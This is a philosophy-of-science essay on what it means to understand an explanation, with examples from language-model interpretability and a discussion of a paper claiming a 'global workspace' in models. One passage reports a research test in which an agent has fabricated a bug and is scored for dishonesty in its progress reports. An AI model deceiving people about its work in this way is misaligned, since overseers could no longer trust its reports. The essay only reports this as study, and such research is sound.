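Siegel rejects several other accounts of the difference. The family version contains more causal information than the bare one, but so does the hiring version, which in his view answers as many what-if questions as the family version does. For example, there would have been no grandchildren if someone had stolen the letter from the mail truck. Woodward, following Lewis, says that the bare version misleads because the connection is unstable, and a small change in circumstances would have broken it. But all four versions describe the same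 history, so the connection is equally unstable in each. Covering the whole period doesn't make the family version better either, since the vague version also does that.

Ylikoski and Kuorikoski (2010), in *Dissecting explanatory power*, list five ways one explanation can be better than another: non-sensitivity (much the same as stability), precision, factual accuracy, integration with other knowledge, and cognitive salience (how easily people can follow the reasoning). Siegel argues that the first four don't distinguish the versions. He thinks cognitive salience is on the right track, but he refuses to count it as part of an explanation's power, because it depends on the reader.

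Saatsi (2022), in *Explanatory Power*, distinguishes a factive dimension of explanatory power, which is how an explanation relates to reality, from a pragmatic one, which is how it relates to the people who use it. A less drastic description could be that the family and hiring versions do equally well on the factive dimension but differ on the pragmatic one.

### Siegel's definition and the four states

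Siegel's own proposal has two conditions. A model M gives a person A understanding of a phenomenon P if and only if:

1. M explains P.
2. A mentally represents the explanatory relations between M's parts and P in what Siegel calls the "bearing on" manner.

The phrase comes from Velleman's discussion of Mink. People have this kind of understanding when they see how the events of a story lead to its ending. The model needn't be a story, since a flowchart or an imagined machine in motion can also produce this understanding. Whether it does depends on the person. Someone who already knows about X's life might understand from the bare version, while someone else might study a good diagram for a week before seeing how it works.

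Because the two conditions are independent, there are four possible states:

| | The account is correct | The account is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person sees the causes as bearing on the outcome | Understanding | Mere sense of understanding, or misunderstanding |
| The person doesn't see this | Explaining without understanding | Non-understanding |

In the Dallas case, a person understands if the two-step account is right and they see how the Texas features lead to "Austin". Someone who knows only that suppressing a certain numbered group changes the answer can explain something without understanding it. Readers of a diagram that was wrong but easy to follow could have a mere sense of understanding. Someone who had a wrong list of causes and couldn't see how they led to a result would be in the state of non-understanding.

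Siegel says that the "bearing on" manner has no accuracy conditions, so a person can represent a false causal claim in this way as readily as a true one. People therefore can't tell by introspection whether they understand or only seem to. Even on a theory that makes understanding a mental state, someone has to check the account against the world.

### Do the versions answer the same questions?

Siegel's argument against the ability account works only if the family and hiring versions support equally many what-if inferences. He says they do but doesn't count them, and it isn't obvious how to, since one question can always be divided into several. We can still test both versions on a few what-if questions.

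Suppose X's dissertation had been dull. A reader of the hiring version can infer that Lewis might not have written the letter and that the grandchildren might not exist, while the family version leaves out the dissertation. Now suppose that Lewis had refused to write and another referee had got X the same job. A reader of the family version can infer that the grandchildren would probably still exist, because the letter mattered only by getting X to Cornell. They can also say what would have happened if X had taken the job and never met the partner. A reader of the hiring version can only guess in these two cases, because it leaves out what the job led to.

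The hiring version answers extra questions about whether the letter was written and had its effect. The family version instead covers the steps between the letter and the grandchildren, so the reader can infer when the letter *wouldn't* have mattered. Even if both versions answered the same number of questions, Kuorikoski and Ylikoski could say that the inferences from the family version are more important.

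The vague version is a bigger problem for Siegel's argument. It refers to the same events as the family version, but its reader doesn't know whether Y is the partner or whether A and B are the children, and so can't say what would have happened if X had never met Y. Siegel is right that stability belongs to the causal history, however one describes it. But Kuorikoski and Ylikoski measure understanding by what a person can infer, and that does depend on the description.

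Siegel concedes that the family version may give its readers an inferential ability that the bare and hiring versions don't. But he replies that this ability is a reliable outward sign of understanding, and that equating the two would be behaviourism. His view is reasonable, since most people would also distinguish pain from wincing. But if the ability already distinguishes the family version from the other two, the letter case can't show that understanding requires anything more.

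His scientific examples are stronger. The ideal gas law, $pV = nRT$, relates a gas's pressure $p$ and volume $V$ to its amount $n$ and temperature $T$, with $R$ a constant. Someone who has the formula can work out that doubling the absolute temperature of the gas in a sealed, rigid container doubles its pressure. They can answer many such questions without knowing how heat raises pressure. Learning that molecules in a hotter gas move faster and hit the walls harder and more often helps them understand how.

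Kuorikoski and Ylikoski could reply that the molecular account also answers new questions, such as what happens when the molecules fill much of the container. That seems true, but it doesn't quite answer the objection, because by ordinary standards the person with the formula doesn't fully understand even the changes they can calculate. A person who has the weights of a neural network is an extreme case of this. So how a person arrives at the answer seems to matter, as well as whether it is right.

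### The undefined term

The weakest part of Siegel's account is the term "bearing on", which he calls primitive, meaning he doesn't define it in simpler terms. He does say that a person in this state views a cause in light of its outcome and finds the cause's role clear. But finding a cause's role clear is very close to understanding it, so the definition is nearly circular. Every theory has undefined terms, and this wouldn't matter much if we could tell independently when someone is in the state.

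Siegel cites some psychological evidence, including a study in which Ash and colleagues asked people to tell the story in a picture book about a boy who loses a pet frog and later finds it. They scored whether people recognised the frog at the end as the one from the beginning. People with progressive aphasia or frontotemporal dementia had trouble with this, while another research group found the ability intact in people with episodic amnesia. Siegel treats the ability as necessary for seeing one event as bearing on another. But nearly everyone who reads an interpretability paper could follow the frog story, so this test wouldn't distinguish readers who understand the circuit from those who don't.

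He also cites experiments by Hegarty, Kriz and colleagues in which people looked at still diagrams of machines. Their eye movements suggested that they were imagining the parts in motion, and people who did this tended to understand the machine better. This is closer to what Siegel needs, but the experimenters measured understanding with troubleshooting questions, which are a kind of what-if question. The evidence that the mental state matters therefore relies on a test of ability.

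It is also unclear what Siegel's account implies about the Dallas diagram. One of his examples is a 1952 scheme in which James Watson drew arrows from DNA to RNA and from RNA to protein. Siegel says that it didn't promote understanding, because it named some of the parts without showing how they interact. Modern accounts, which describe how the DNA unzips and what the ribosome does, are much better. "Dallas, then Texas, then Austin" looks rather like Watson's arrows, as it doesn't show how the network retrieves the capital. But it also looks like the family version of the letter story. Siegel allows that understanding may come in degrees, so he could say that the Dallas diagram gives a little understanding, though it is hard to say how little without a definition.

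Wilkenfeld (2013), in *Understanding as representation manipulability*, agrees that understanding involves representing something in the mind, but holds that practical effects determine which representations count. Siegel could borrow this and say that "bearing on" is whatever state normally enables people to make the right inferences. "Bearing on" would then no longer be primitive, and other people could test for it.

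### Seeing consequences without calculating

Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks give a different account of the person who can only calculate. According to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of de Regt's book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences in qualitative terms "without performing exact calculations". People who picture the gas molecules in a sealed container can see that heating it must raise the pressure, even if they can't say by how much. People who have only the formula may need to calculate the pressure to find this out, just as a network's owner has to run the network to find out what it will do.

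Whether a theory is intelligible depends on the skills of the people using it. De Regt surveys nearly three centuries of physics and finds that scientists have relied on mechanical models and on theories they could visualise, but neither worked in every period. A story might also be one of several aids. A researcher who is fluent with attribution graphs may see the consequences without a story, while a newcomer needs one.

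De Regt's standard for understanding a phenomenon is more lenient than Siegel's. It requires a consistent explanation that fits the observations and is based on an intelligible theory, but the theory needn't be true. The reviewer objects that just-so stories, which people make up to fit what they already know, might meet this standard. An untested circuit diagram with well-chosen labels might meet it for the same reason. But de Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, also describes understanding as the ability to use a theory to predict how a system behaves. If people check those predictions on new cases, many just-so stories should fail.

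Alison Hills also emphasizes ability. *Understanding* (Sullivan 2017) discusses her view using the example of a house that burns down because old nine-volt batteries sparked in their box. The owner knows how such batteries work and sees how tape over the terminals would have prevented the fire. He tells his young daughter only that old batteries caught fire. She knows why the house burned down, but she couldn't explain it or say how to prevent another fire. For Hills, the owner grasps the connection because he has it "under [his] control", meaning he can explain it, draw conclusions from it and do the same in similar cases.

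Kareem Khalifa thinks that we can describe all this as knowledge. He is what Kelp calls an "explanationist", someone who holds that understanding is essentially knowledge of correct explanations, whereas "manipulationists" hold that it is a special kind of ability. Khalifa's central notion is the *explanatory nexus*, which a review of his *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes as the set of all correct explanations of something, together with the relations between them. People understand something better as they grasp more of its nexus, and as their grasp comes to resemble scientific knowledge. According to New Books Network's summary of the book, they improve their grasp by comparing plausible alternative explanations and rejecting some of them. On this view, the father understands better than his daughter because he knows more.

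Siegel objects that an earlier form of Khalifa's view can't distinguish the four versions of the letter story. On that view, grasping an explanation means being able to pick out the correct one from its rivals, and all four versions are correct. Khalifa can give a better answer using the nexus, because the family version includes the relations that connect the letter to the grandchildren. Sullivan's conclusion also supports Khalifa's view. She accepts that understanding requires abilities, but argues that ordinary knowledge involves the same kind of cognitive ability. If so, the father's abilities don't show that he has anything beyond knowledge.

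Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, applies the ideas of de Regt and of Kuorikoski and Ylikoski to machine learning. He argues that no true scientific explanations of deep neural networks' outputs are available to us, partly because nobody can look inside the hidden layers to check one. He therefore proposes judging people's understanding of a system by how successfully they use it. His argument about access may hold for outsiders studying a commercial model, but Lindsey and colleagues read and changed Haiku's activations. Success in use is also too weak a standard for interpretability, because someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year may predict its answers very well without knowing how it computes them. To test whether people understand the mechanism, one has to ask them about changes inside it.

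### Two researchers with the same results

Imagine two researchers, Ines and Paul, who study a model that completes the Dallas prompt much as Haiku does. They have found a "state" group of features, an "answer" group in later layers and a "shortcut" group. Their score is the logit for "Austin" minus the logit for "Sacramento", so a positive score favours "Austin". They patch in values from a run on the Oakland prompt, let the rest of the network recompute, and get these invented results:

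| Groups patched from the Oakland run | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| State | −2 |
| Answer | −2 |
| State and answer | −2 |
| Shortcut | 2 |

A colleague proposes a new experiment, patching the state group while holding the answer group at its original Dallas values. Paul predicts a score of −2 because patching the state group earlier lowered the score by 8. Ines notices that patching both groups did no more than patching either one, and infers that the state group affects the score only through the answer group. She therefore predicts that the score will stay at 6. They run the experiment and get 6.

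The table didn't guarantee this result. It could have looked the same if the network had favoured "Austin" strongly only when the state and answer groups both pointed to Texas, and if the state group had also affected the output directly. Paul's prediction would then have been right, so Ines's account of the mechanism could have failed.

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski would say that Ines understands the model better than Paul, but that this is a difference of degree, since Paul can also answer some questions. Hills would say that Ines has the relation between the groups under her control. De Regt and Dieks would add that her account of the model is intelligible to her because she can see the consequence without working through the network's arithmetic. Khalifa can say that Ines knows how the two effects are related, which Paul doesn't, and that she learned this by rejecting the idea that the groups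 act separately.

Siegel would take Ines's success as a sign that she sees how the state group affects the answer. Paul has the same correct table, so he may be able to explain without understanding. Or he may have a vivid picture of two groups that each push towards "Austin", in which case he has only a sense of understanding. Siegel's account also allows that Ines applied a rule of thumb about joint effects without seeing anything. We can't tell from one correct prediction whether she did.

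### A test by untried interventions

The accounts differ on what Ines has, but much the same test could work for all of them. The researcher commits to a prediction about an intervention that nobody has tried, and then someone performs the intervention. The test needs careful design because a researcher could pass it in several ways without understanding.

One is to extend the table by simple arithmetic. If the colleague had proposed patching the state and shortcut groups together, Paul would have predicted −6 by subtracting 8 and 4 from the original score. Ines would have predicted the same because she thinks the two routes are separate, so the question wouldn't have distinguished Paul from Ines. A good question has different answers under the proposed mechanism and under the simplest reading of the data.

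People may also guess from the labels. Anyone who knows some geography can predict that replacing a "Texas" group with a "California" group will produce "Sacramento". The examiner can replace the labels with numbers, so that the person has to reason from the connections. Letting the person use diagrams and pen and paper seems fair, but letting them run the network doesn't, because it would supply the answer they are supposed to infer.

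A person can also answer correctly by luck. Sullivan contrasts a skilled potter with a beginner who happens to produce a vase while playing with the clay. The beginner made a vase once but lacks the ability to make vases, which requires succeeding reliably when conditions vary somewhat. The examiner should therefore ask several questions of different kinds. If each has three equally likely answers (the score rises, falls or stays the same), a person who guesses has a one in three chance of getting a single question right, but only a one in 243 chance of getting five right.

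The same test, slightly changed, can measure what a narrative adds. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski suggest comparing the correct inferences people can make with and without an external aid, and checking whether the aid gives them false beliefs about their own abilities. An experimenter could give one group of readers the table and another group the table and a narrative, then ask both groups for predictions and how confident they are in them. If the readers with the narrative predict better, it has helped them understand, but if they are only more confident, it has made them overestimate their understanding.

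## Unification: when one account of many facts is more likely to be true

Ines predicted the new patching result correctly because she had joined several results under one assumption, while Paul had only a list of separate effects. Some philosophers think explanation consists of joining facts in this way. This leaves open whether an account that joins many facts is more likely to be true.

### Fewer facts, or fewer patterns

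In *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974), Michael Friedman argued that science gives understanding by reducing the number of independent phenomena that people have to accept without explanation. His example is the kinetic theory of gases. Before it, people had to accept one law about pressure and volume, another about how fast gases diffuse, and further facts about how much heat they absorb. The theory derives all of these from the assumption that molecules obey the laws of mechanics. People still have to accept without explanation that molecules obey those laws, but they have fewer independent facts to accept than before.

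It is difficult to count laws, since "All planets move in ellipses" could be one law or one law for each planet. Friedman tried to count statements that people could accept on separate evidence, but Philip Kitcher showed that his definition excluded many ordinary explanations because they use several laws at once.

Kitcher's version, in *Explanatory Unification* (1981) and *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), counts patterns of argument instead of facts. A pattern is an argument with blanks, plus instructions for filling them. One pattern in Newtonian mechanics is to list the forces on a body, write down its equation of motion and solve it, whether the body is a planet or a pendulum. The best set of explanations derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns, and the patterns must be *stringent*, meaning the instructions tightly restrict what may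 go in the blanks.

If we replace the names in the Dallas story with blanks, we get a general pattern: the prompt mentions a place in S, features for S become active, and those features promote the capital of S. Patel and colleagues found suitable features for nearly all their questions of this type, so the one pattern covers many facts about Gemma.

### Unity without explanation

Kitcher himself raised the problem of spurious unification. The single pattern "God wants p to be true; whatever God wants to be true is true; therefore p" yields every fact. Kitcher rejects it as not stringent, because any sentence can replace p. In interpretability, the explanation "The model said Y because its features for Y were active" has the same problem. Without an independent way to identify those features, it would fit every output of every model.

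Explanations that run backwards, from effect to cause, are harder to exclude. One can derive the length of a flagpole's shadow from the flagpole's height and the position of the Sun. One can also derive the height from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Kitcher replied that science already has a pattern for deriving the sizes of objects from how they came about, which also works for objects in the dark, so a pattern for deriving sizes from shadows would be superfluous. Eric Barnes (1992) objected that this reply fails for Newtonian mechanics, where one pattern derives later positions of the planets from earlier ones and an equally economical pattern derives earlier positions from later ones, though only the first looks like an explanation.

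Kitcher thought that our idea of causal order comes from the most unified set of explanations, so he couldn't simply appeal to causes to say why a pole's height explains the length of its shadow and not the reverse. Woodward can, because moving the lamp changes the shadow but not the pole. Similarly, a researcher might find one formula that recovers the activity of "Texas" features from that of later "say Austin" features on hundreds of prompts. The formula would be very economical, but patching the later features would show that the earlier ones don't depend on them.

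Conspiracy theories are the most familiar problem for treating unification as a sign of truth. Brian Keeley's *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999) points out that they typically explain everything the official story does, along with odd details it leaves unexplained. If we judged accounts only by how much they unify, we would often prefer the conspiracy theory. Its believers can even take a lack of evidence as a sign of how good the cover-up was.

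### Unification in bits

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, put unification into a formula. They want a general way to choose between rival explanations in mechanistic interpretability, and they open with a network for which two teams had published mutually inconsistent ones. Let $E$ be an explanation and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the facts. How well $E$ fits all the facts together splits into two parts:

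$$\log P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E) = \sum_i \log P(x_i \mid E) + \text{CoEx}(E).$$

The sum is *descriptiveness*, or how well $E$ accounts for each fact taken alone. *Co-explanation* is the rest:

$$\text{CoEx}(E) = \log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}.$$

This quantity is positive when the probability $E$ gives to all the facts together is higher than the product of the probabilities it gives to each one, which is what the joint probability would be if the facts were independent. With base-2 logarithms, the quantity is measured in bits, and each additional bit doubles the ratio of the joint probability to the product. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "unification" only for the average of this quantity over the data expected if $E$ were true, so unification in their sense depends on the explanation alone.

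In an invented example, an intervention on a network changes both the capital and the language that the network names for a country. Account E assumes one shared representation of the country. The intervention might have missed that representation, so under E each change has a probability of only 0.5. But an intervention that hits it should affect both answers, so under E the probability of both changes together is 0.45. A rival account assumes a separate representation for each task, and assumes that the intervention very probably hits each one, independently of the other.

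| | One shared cause (E) | Two separate causes |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each fact | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Probability of both facts | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Co-explanation | 0.85 bits | 0 bits |
| Prior, if each cause has prior 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Prior × probability of both facts | 0.045 | 0.0081 |

An account's *prior* is its probability before anyone saw the facts. If the priors are equal, the facts make the rival 1.8 times as probable as E (0.81 to 0.45), even though the rival co-explains nothing. E's 0.85 bits don't raise its probability further, because the 0.45 already includes them.

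Equal priors are unfair to E, though, because the rival assumes two causes and E assumes one. If each assumed cause has a prior of 0.1 and the two are independent, the rival starts at 0.01, and E leads by 0.045 to 0.0081, or about 5.6 to 1. So in this example, unification makes E more likely to be true only because it requires fewer assumptions.

The advantage also depends on how likely the second cause is given the first. If networks that have one of these representations usually have the other too, then assuming both is only slightly less probable than assuming one, and the rival account becomes the more probable one once the second has a probability above about 0.56 given the first. Counting assumptions is also not enough. A conspiracy theory may posit only one conspiracy, but if that requires thousands of people to keep a secret for decades, its prior probability is tiny.

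### Myrvold's account and the debate about it

Wayne Myrvold (2003), in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification*, seems to disagree, since he argues that unifying evidence does contribute directly to the support a hypothesis gets from it. His measure is co-explanation minus a second term:

$$U(E) = \log \frac{P(x_1, x_2 \mid E)}{P(x_1 \mid E)\,P(x_2 \mid E)} - \log \frac{P(x_1, x_2)}{P(x_1)\,P(x_2)}.$$

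The second term is how strongly the two facts go together anyway, before we assume $E$. If everybody already expected them to occur together, a hypothesis gets no credit for saying so. Myrvold shows that the total support for $E$ is then a sum of three parts:

$$\log \frac{P(E \mid x_1, x_2)}{P(E)} = \log \frac{P(x_1 \mid E)}{P(x_1)} + \log \frac{P(x_2 \mid E)}{P(x_2)} + U(E).$$

This is consistent with the example. Suppose its two accounts are the only possibilities and have equal priors. Each fact then has an overall probability of 0.7 and both together 0.63, so E gains 0.49 bits from unification. But E also loses 0.49 bits on each fact, because it gives each fact a lower probability than the average of the two accounts. The two losses together outweigh the gain, so E's probability falls from 0.5 to about 0.36.

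Marc Lange (2004) replied that unification in Myrvold's sense is both too easy and too difficult to achieve. It might be too easy because the bare hypothesis "these two interventions succeed or fail together" makes each fact informative about the other but explains neither. Jonah Schupbach (2005) argued that five proposed counterexamples clarify the account without refuting it. In *On the Evidential Import of Unification* (2017), Myrvold distinguished making facts more informative about each other from tracing them to a common origin, and argued that only the first adds to the support that the facts give a hypothesis. Thomas Blanchard (2018) answered that explanatory unification can matter by affecting how plausible a hypothesis is before the evidence comes in.

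Blanchard's answer fits the example well, where the common origin helped E only through its prior. It is harder to apply to interpretability, because we would have to say how probable it is that a network contains a given kind of part. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe three ways to measure an explanation's simplicity: the number of entities it posits, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These can rank explanations differently, and they say that the right measure for interpretability is still an open question. So nobody yet knows how to calculate the prior, which decided the example, for a real network.

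### Success on new data, and being hard to vary

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a property an *explanatory virtue* if explanations that have it are more likely to be true. They distinguish virtues from *values*, the properties that researchers prize in practice. Their list of virtues includes accuracy (fit to the known facts), *precision* (allowing only a narrow range of outcomes), internal consistency, falsifiability and appeal to general laws. They mark only simplicity, success on new data and being hard to vary as the most important virtues for choosing between explanations, which leaves out unification.

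Success on new data, which they call *fruitfulness*, is the probability $P(x_I \mid E)$ that an explanation assigns to data $x_I$ that weren't available when someone devised it. They compare it to a machine-learning model's performance on test data that weren't used to train it.

The idea that good explanations are hard to vary comes from the physicist David Deutsch. Roughly, one shouldn't be able to adjust the explanation to fit contrary data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that $E$ is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

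$$hv(E) = \log P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E) - k(E),$$

where $k$ measures complexity. Any small edit should then either worsen the fit or add complexity that the improvement doesn't pay for. Before the swap experiment, "Dallas, then Texas, then Austin" wasn't hard to vary, since "Dallas, then a list of cities, then Austin" fitted Haiku's answer just as well. After Haiku had answered "Sacramento", replacing the middle step had a cost.

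A story fitted to results afterwards has made no predictions about new data, and its details are often replaceable. Its good fit also means little, because the author would have changed the story if the results had been different. Suppose an experiment could have come out in eight ways, and the author would have found a fitting story for each. In effect, the author's general approach gave each outcome a probability of one in eight. If another account had given the actual outcome a probability of one half beforehand, that outcome would support it four times as strongly, other things being equal, even if the two final stories were word for word the same.

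Current methods fall short of these virtues in different ways. Ayonrinde and Jaburi credit sparse autoencoders with some co-explanation, because one dictionary of features must account for all of a layer's activations. But researchers can always enlarge the dictionary or let more features be active, and some features have little effect on what the model does, so they act as free parameters. Circuit studies explain causes well but do little to unify facts, since most describe a single task. An exception is the *induction head*, a part of the attention mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it a more likely prediction. The same heads contribute to many tasks, so one account of them helps explain many behaviours.

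### A large unifying claim

In July 2026 Anthropic published a far more ambitious unification. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) claim that a small, privileged part of a model's activations works like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists find in the brain. According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes at once without our awareness, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity that all the other processes can read. Anthropic's short summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), introduces the idea by contrasting posture, which we control without noticing, with an image that pops into one's head. The full paper takes no position on whether models have subjective experience.

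The team found the supposed workspace with a tool called the *Jacobian lens*. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change in the activations $h_\ell$ at one position $t$ would alter the final layer's activations at that position and every later one, and averaged the result over positions and a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

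Combining $J_\ell$ with the step that turns final activations into logits gives one direction for each vocabulary token. On average, this direction makes the model more likely to say that token now or later. The *J-space* is the set of points reachable by adding up a few of these directions, typically no more than 25. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

Gurnee and colleagues selected these directions only for their connection with speech. They then tested, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, for five properties that the theory associates with conscious access.

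| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Ask the model to think of a sport, then swap "Soccer" for "Rugby" | It names rugby |
| Control by instruction | Tell it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence | "orange" tops the readout in several layers |
| Internal reasoning | Ask about the legs of the animal that spins webs, and swap "spider" for "ant" | The answer changes from 8 to 6 |
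| Flexible use | Swap "France" for "China" in questions about capital, language and continent | All three answers fit China |
| Selectivity | Swap "Spanish" for "French" in tasks about a Spanish passage | It says the language is French, but still continues the passage in Spanish |

These are single examples, and swaps worked less reliably across larger sets of questions. On 50 two-step questions like the Dallas one, swapping the intermediate concept in Sonnet 4.5 produced the matching new answer 70% of the time. Across sixteen kinds of question like those about France, swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the team doubled the swap's strength.

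In Friedman's terms, five facts about the model have become one. But some of their agreement might have occurred anyway, and Myrvold's second term measures how much. All five tests use directions that the team chose for their influence on what the model says. As Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, the effect of these directions on reports is therefore unsurprising. Because the directions are influential, they might also affect many other things.

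The best evidence against this deflationary reading comes from tests that didn't use the lens to find the concept. For 90 two-step questions, the team built a representation of the intermediate concept from average activations, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside typically made up only 10 to 15% of the representation's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of questions. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%. That fell to 6% when the team prevented the change from re-entering the J-space. If any direction carrying the concept were enough to change the answer, the much larger remainder should have had the greater effect.

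### What the claim risked

The workspace account could have failed the selectivity tests. If flexible tasks use the workspace's contents and routine tasks bypass them, the same swap should change some uses of a piece of information and not others. In a second test, the model read text with lines of 40-odd characters. Swapping the represented count for one in the sixties changed the model's answer from "46" to "65" when it was asked for the line's length, but didn't change where it broke the next line. On a simpler account, in which these directions just carry the concept to wherever the model needs it, both should have changed.

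The team also removed the ten most active J-space directions at each position, except those for tokens the model was about to output. The heaviest version of this ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely affected performance on multiple-choice knowledge tests and sentiment judgements.

Another prediction came from the theory's treatment of ambiguity. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes an invited reply to the paper by Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory. Their first draft objected that the paper hadn't shown *ignition*, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of one interpretation into the workspace, and proposed presenting stimuli of graded strength.

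Gurnee and colleagues report a similar experiment in the published paper. They blended the input representations of two countries in varying proportions, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers the activations followed the proportions smoothly. From about 38% of the way through the model they settled near one country or the other, which is where the team's other measurements had placed the start of the workspace. The agreement is impressive because the team measured the settling without the lens. But the prediction was less risky than it looks. Earlier work by Janiak and colleagues, which the paper cites, had found sharp boundaries of this kind in middle layers, so someone who knew that work could have expected the result without believing in a workspace.

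The prediction of most practical interest was about training. If models reason silently with representations of what they might say, changing what a model would say when asked to reflect should change how it behaves when nobody asks. The team trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer interruptions with reflections on ethical principles, then tested it without interruptions. On a test in which an agent has fabricated a software bug and must report on its progress, the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-space directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised it back to 0.22.

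Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind and wrote another of the replies, liked this experiment but didn't count it as much evidence for the paper's main claims, because various theories about models could have led to it. He was right to apply this test, because a successful prediction favours an account only over rivals that made the result less probable.

### How easily the account could be varied

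The workspace account can accommodate a failed swap in at least two ways. The lens has a direction only for concepts that are single tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues regard it as an imperfect approximation to the model's real workspace, so the concept may have been in the workspace in a form that the lens can't represent. They say this about number words, for which swaps worked poorly, and add that the model may instead compute with small integers outside the workspace. Either explanation could be true, but an account that allows both rules out little about how the model handles numbers.

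The definition of "automatic" can also make the claim impossible to refute. According to the theory, automatic tasks don't need the workspace, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define an automatic task, for a language model, as one that doesn't need the J-space. That would make the claim true by definition. They chose the language and line-length tasks because the distinction seemed clear there, so those tests remain valid. But they admit that they can't say in advance whether an arbitrary task will use the J-space. Until someone can, much of the claim's apparent scope comes from classifying tasks after seeing the results.

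### One workspace, or several things that one tool finds

In the third reply, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long separate three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. The second is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms controlling what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that the stream has the structure of a global workspace, which in the original theory connects specialised modules and broadcasts to all of them. Butlin and colleagues find strong support for the weakest claim and signs of the second. They don't object to the name "global workspace", but they note, as Gurnee and colleagues do, that the paper doesn't show separate modules.

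Their doubt about the middle claim concerns unification. Some representations might be accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, each by its own mechanism. The lens would find both, because both can lead to words. The representations' wide influence wouldn't show a common cause either, since we would expect the lens to pick out directions with large effects.

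Dehaene and Naccache are more favourable and call the finding a landmark, but they still list differences from the brain. The main one is that a transformer passes information forward through its layers and has no self-sustaining loops of activity. Another is that around 25 directions can be active at once, whereas most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. The team's later tests narrowed that gap. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at a time, and one or two in any single layer.

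Nanda accepts that models have a "cognitive space" for intermediate results and offers no strong opinion on whether it resembles a global workspace. He expects such a space because, if many circuits produce a concept and many others use it, it is efficient for all of them to represent it by the same direction, much as parts of a program share an interface. This would explain the results on reasoning and flexible use without any theory of consciousness. It doesn't explain how models can hold a concept in mind on instruction. Nanda says that this ability surprised him and that he has no good hypothesis about how it works.

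Nanda and two junior researchers also repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on reports, instructing the model to think of something worked moderately well, and the multilingual results held up. But on two-step questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, and the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed. Nanda suggests that the questions were too easy, the model was weaker, or his team made mistakes. These suggestions are sensible, but they are adjustments after the fact, and he warns that it is easy to read too much into post-hoc analysis.

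A claim can't be more probable than another claim that it entails, so no experiment could make a full global workspace more likely than a set of accessible representations. The stronger claim is worth making only if it lets us answer more what-if questions. For example, the team identified attention heads that copy J-space contents from one position to another with unusual strength and accuracy. When they disabled these heads, the rate at which the model reported a concept they had planted in its activations fell from 0.54 to 0.09, while disabling random heads did not lower it. If the heads are part of one shared mechanism, disabling them should also damage two-step reasoning and the ability to hold a concept in mind, whereas some of these abilities should survive if the J-space is a collection of separate mechanisms that all happen to lead to words.

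## The feeling of understanding and how far it can be trusted

Most readers of the workspace paper won't wait for that experiment before judging the account by whether it makes sense to them. People commonly take this sense of understanding as a sign that an explanation is correct.

### Trout's argument

Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that people shouldn't treat the feeling of understanding as a sign that an explanation is correct. He thinks the feeling is a kind of confidence that a question has been adequately answered, and that people stop looking for explanations when they have it. Galen presumably had it when he blamed melancholy on black bile, and so did the alchemists. Darwin had it too, about natural selection. The feeling accompanies both true and false theories, and Trout attributes much of it to two well-documented biases, overconfidence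 and hindsight.

The first is hindsight bias. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting with Mao. Afterwards they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened, and underestimated those they had given to events they believed hadn't. After three to six months, 84% showed the bias. Trout points out that anyone who explains a result is in the same position, because they already know how it turned out.

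He suggests a rude way to demonstrate this. You tell a colleague that a famous experiment found people more likely to help a stranger when more bystanders are present. The colleague will probably say that this is obvious and explain why. You then reveal that the experiment found the opposite.

The second bias is overconfidence. Fischhoff and two colleagues asked people about common causes of death and had them state the odds that their answers were right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time, but they would have been right about 99% of the time if their odds had been accurate. Even at odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right only 85 to 90% of the time. Physicists and economists show the same bias in their own subjects.

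These figures don't fully support Trout's conclusion. He says that the sense of understanding would have to correlate positively with accuracy to count in an explanation's favour, and he denies that it does. But people in this experiment, though badly overconfident, were right more often when they were surer. The questions were also about facts, and Trout simply says there is no reason to expect people to do better when they answer "why?".

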